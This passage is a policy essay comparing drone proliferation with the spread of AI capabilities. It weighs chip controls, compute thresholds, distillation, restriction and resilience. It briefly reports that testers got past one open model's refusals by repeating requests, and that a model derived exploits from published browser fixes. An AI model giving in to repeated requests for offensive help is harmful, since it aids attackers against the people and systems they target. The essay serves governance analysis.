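The argument from drones to AI is that only a few rich actors have a dangerous capability at first, and then civilian industry makes it cheap. In this argument, governments try to restrict the ingredients but fail, many more people acquire the capability, some of them misuse it, and defenders cannot afford to keep up.

This history starts with a technology becoming cheap, and that description fits AI better than it fits drones. The Reaper never became cheap, and the small drones that spread could do only some of its work. With AI, the price of reaching a given score on a given test has collapsed. Civilian demand matters at least as much for AI as it did for drones, whose makers used sensors that the phone industry had paid to develop. Programmers pay for models that can analyze code, and attackers can use the same ability to find flaws.

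Drones and AI models are less alike in what it takes to make more of them. An army that wants a million drones needs millions of motors, so China could still raise prices years after FPV drones had become common. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, and the copy can be downloaded in another country. AISI notes that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to withdraw it, monitor its use or ban a user. The chance to control drones shrank gradually as workshops and suppliers multiplied, but the chance to control an AI model can disappear within hours of its weights being published.

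Before that release, governments have more control over AI than they had over small drones, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of scarce chips. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chip controls therefore resemble the MTCR's controls on missiles, which worked fairly well when only a few countries made the critical parts.

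Even so, the controls leak. An earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) describes Chinese records of $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, when Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Chinese companies have also stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power, so the controls have at best kept the gap from closing.

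Companies can also monitor how people use a closed model, because it runs on the developer's own computers. DJI cannot see what a buyer attaches to a quadcopter, but Anthropic or OpenAI can block a request for help with an attack and close the account. Open models offer little of this protection. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

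Not everyone who gets cheap access to a technology will misuse it. Mexican cartels could bomb American border guards with drones but so far have not, probably because they fear retaliation. The same fear may keep governments and established gangs from launching AI attacks, if they expect investigators to identify them. But a cheap drone usually kills one person or nobody, while Toner thinks a single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions. Restraint by nearly everyone would keep drone deaths low but might not prevent an AI-assisted attack on that scale.

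Defenders have better prospects in software than at sea, where one naval interceptor costs as much as 57 Houthi drones. A software company can write a fix once and send it to every user at almost no cost, and the best closed models can help find the flaw before attackers do. The weak point is the delay before users receive the fix. Firefox's developers publish their fixes before shipping them, and Lee found that, for six releases of the browser, GLM-5.3 could work backwards from the fixes to an attack.

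Biology may be much less favourable. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A cure also needs trials, factories and time, which a faster computer does not supply.

### Payload limits and compute thresholds

The MTCR sorts drones by payload and range, and some AI rules similarly sort models by the computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

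Both thresholds rely on a measurable proxy for danger, and both can miss what they were meant to cover. GPT-4 took an estimated 21 trillion trillion operations to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 trillion trillion and scored 148. The European presumption covers GPT-4 but not the far more capable Kimi. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored 147 with perhaps 86 times as much computation as Kimi, though Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok speculative.

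A compute threshold goes out of date faster than a payload limit. The MTCR's 500 kg limit reflects the likely weight of a crude nuclear warhead, which has not changed much. Better algorithms, however, keep reducing the computation an AI system needs to reach a given dangerous ability. If they halve it every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold every two and a half years to keep covering systems with that ability. The rule would soon apply to universities and small companies. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

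Compute thresholds work better for frontier models. The largest training runs are few, expensive and hard to hide, and Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear there first. A government can therefore use a threshold to choose which new models to test, as long as it doesn't assume that models below the threshold are safe. Tests of a model's abilities would be a better basis for deciding whether to release it.

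American export rules have had a similar gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

### Keeping dangerous models scarce

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the fullest case for restricting access in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track advanced chips, companies to secure model weights against theft, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse. Toner accepts much of their diagnosis, including that a single attack could be catastrophic and that some people would attempt one, but disagrees about how long access can be restricted. Toner argues that keeping a fixed capability scarce indefinitely would require ever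 more intrusive surveillance as its cost fell, and would still fail, but supports limited measures to delay its spread.

The United States tried a hard restriction in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that while officials were still debating how to release the models, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which won wide praise in Silicon Valley.

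The withdrawal shows how quickly a government can act when it already has the legal power, but it probably had little effect on the time available to govern AI. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out around 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed its score on 4 November, 148 days later. The withdrawal covered 19 of those days. It kept customers away from a closed model that Anthropic could already monitor, while the government had no authority over the Chinese companies publishing open models. Washington had the same problem with Reapers, because buyers it refused could turn to China.

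American restrictions could matter more if Chinese companies depend on American models for training. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

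Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. One US official said the US government saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

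Changes in the lag could help show how much distillation matters. If American companies got much better at detecting and blocking distillation, and open models then fell from four months behind to eight, distillation was probably important. If the lag stayed the same, restricting access to American models would do little to extend the time available to govern AI. Chip supplies and research methods would be changing too, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of distillation.

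### Preparing for wide access

People who favour resilience assume that dangerous capabilities will spread, and want society to be ready. Toner's examples include helping power and water companies to rework their security, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sets out a similar approach and sorts measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack, the three types might be prosecuting hackers, patching software and restoring data from backups.

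Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also think restricting models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society fragile if a restriction failed, so defences belong further downstream. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can check who sent it and where its links lead.

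Open models with strong hacking skills have provided an early test of these views. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model so good at finding software flaws that some commentators predicted disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the open model GLM-5.3 reached the same level within months, though "nearly the same" may be more accurate, since it was still five points short on Epoch AI's cyber index. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". Security teams were strained, but public infrastructure did not collapse.

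Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that an open Mythos would have been more or less fine, but now thinks "fine" may understate the turbulence. The episode counts against the prediction of immediate disaster. It is also good evidence for resilience in software, because defenders had several months with the closed models and used some of that time to find and fix flaws. But a couple of months is a short trial, and attackers may need longer to organise. The episode also provides very little evidence about biology, where nobody can send out a patch.

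The normal technology view is right that a new capability usually takes time to cause harm. An attacker with a working Firefox exploit must still lure victims to a website and find a way to profit from their files. This delay gives governments extra time after an open release, but they can't rely on it, because AI agents can increasingly carry out those remaining steps too.

Whether to choose restriction or resilience depends on the capability. Restriction makes the most sense when defence is slow and one failure would be terrible, as with engineered pathogens. Pilz and colleagues want governments to set up mechanisms for such cases in advance. For most hacking skills, a few months' delay followed by wide access may be acceptable if defenders use the delay.

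### Measures for each stage of the window

| Stage | Measures that limit access | Measures that limit harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has shown the capability | Chip controls, protection of model weights against theft, agreed conditions for holding back a release | Tests of how much models help novices, plans and funding for defences |
| While only closed models have it | Customer checks, monitoring of use, delay of equivalent open models | Early access for defenders, faster repair of software |
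| After an open model has it | Controls on physical ingredients, such as synthetic DNA | Routine patching, backups, medical stockpiles, prosecution of attackers |

Governments have to do most of the slow work before the capability appears. A legislature can't write a law, set up an agency and hire staff in the 64 days between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. But it can decide in advance that if a model passes a certain test, say by helping novices grow a dangerous virus, its developer must inform the government and may not publish the weights. Officials would then only have to apply the rule. The rule would bind only developers within the government's jurisdiction, so delaying Chinese open models would require China's agreement.

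Warning time is also the part of the window that governments can lengthen with the least sacrifice. If a developer reports a dangerous ability three months before releasing the model, and open models follow four months after the release, defenders have seven months instead of four. The developer gives up some secrecy, but nobody has to restrict access.

While only closed models have this ability to find software flaws, the most useful step is to give the people who maintain important software, hospitals and power grids access to it before everyone else. They also need staff to fix the flaws it finds, because a small water company with one technician cannot act on a list of a thousand.

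Once an open model offers a capability, there is little point in restricting the same capability in closed models. Chip controls can still limit how many copies an attacker runs at once, which matters for a campaign against thousands of targets but hardly matters for a single attack. Governments can also still punish misuse, as they can with drones, and control things that cannot be copied as easily as a model. For example, if companies that make DNA to order check their customers and refuse dangerous sequences, the check works whichever model the customer used to design them, and it keeps working when a better open model comes out.
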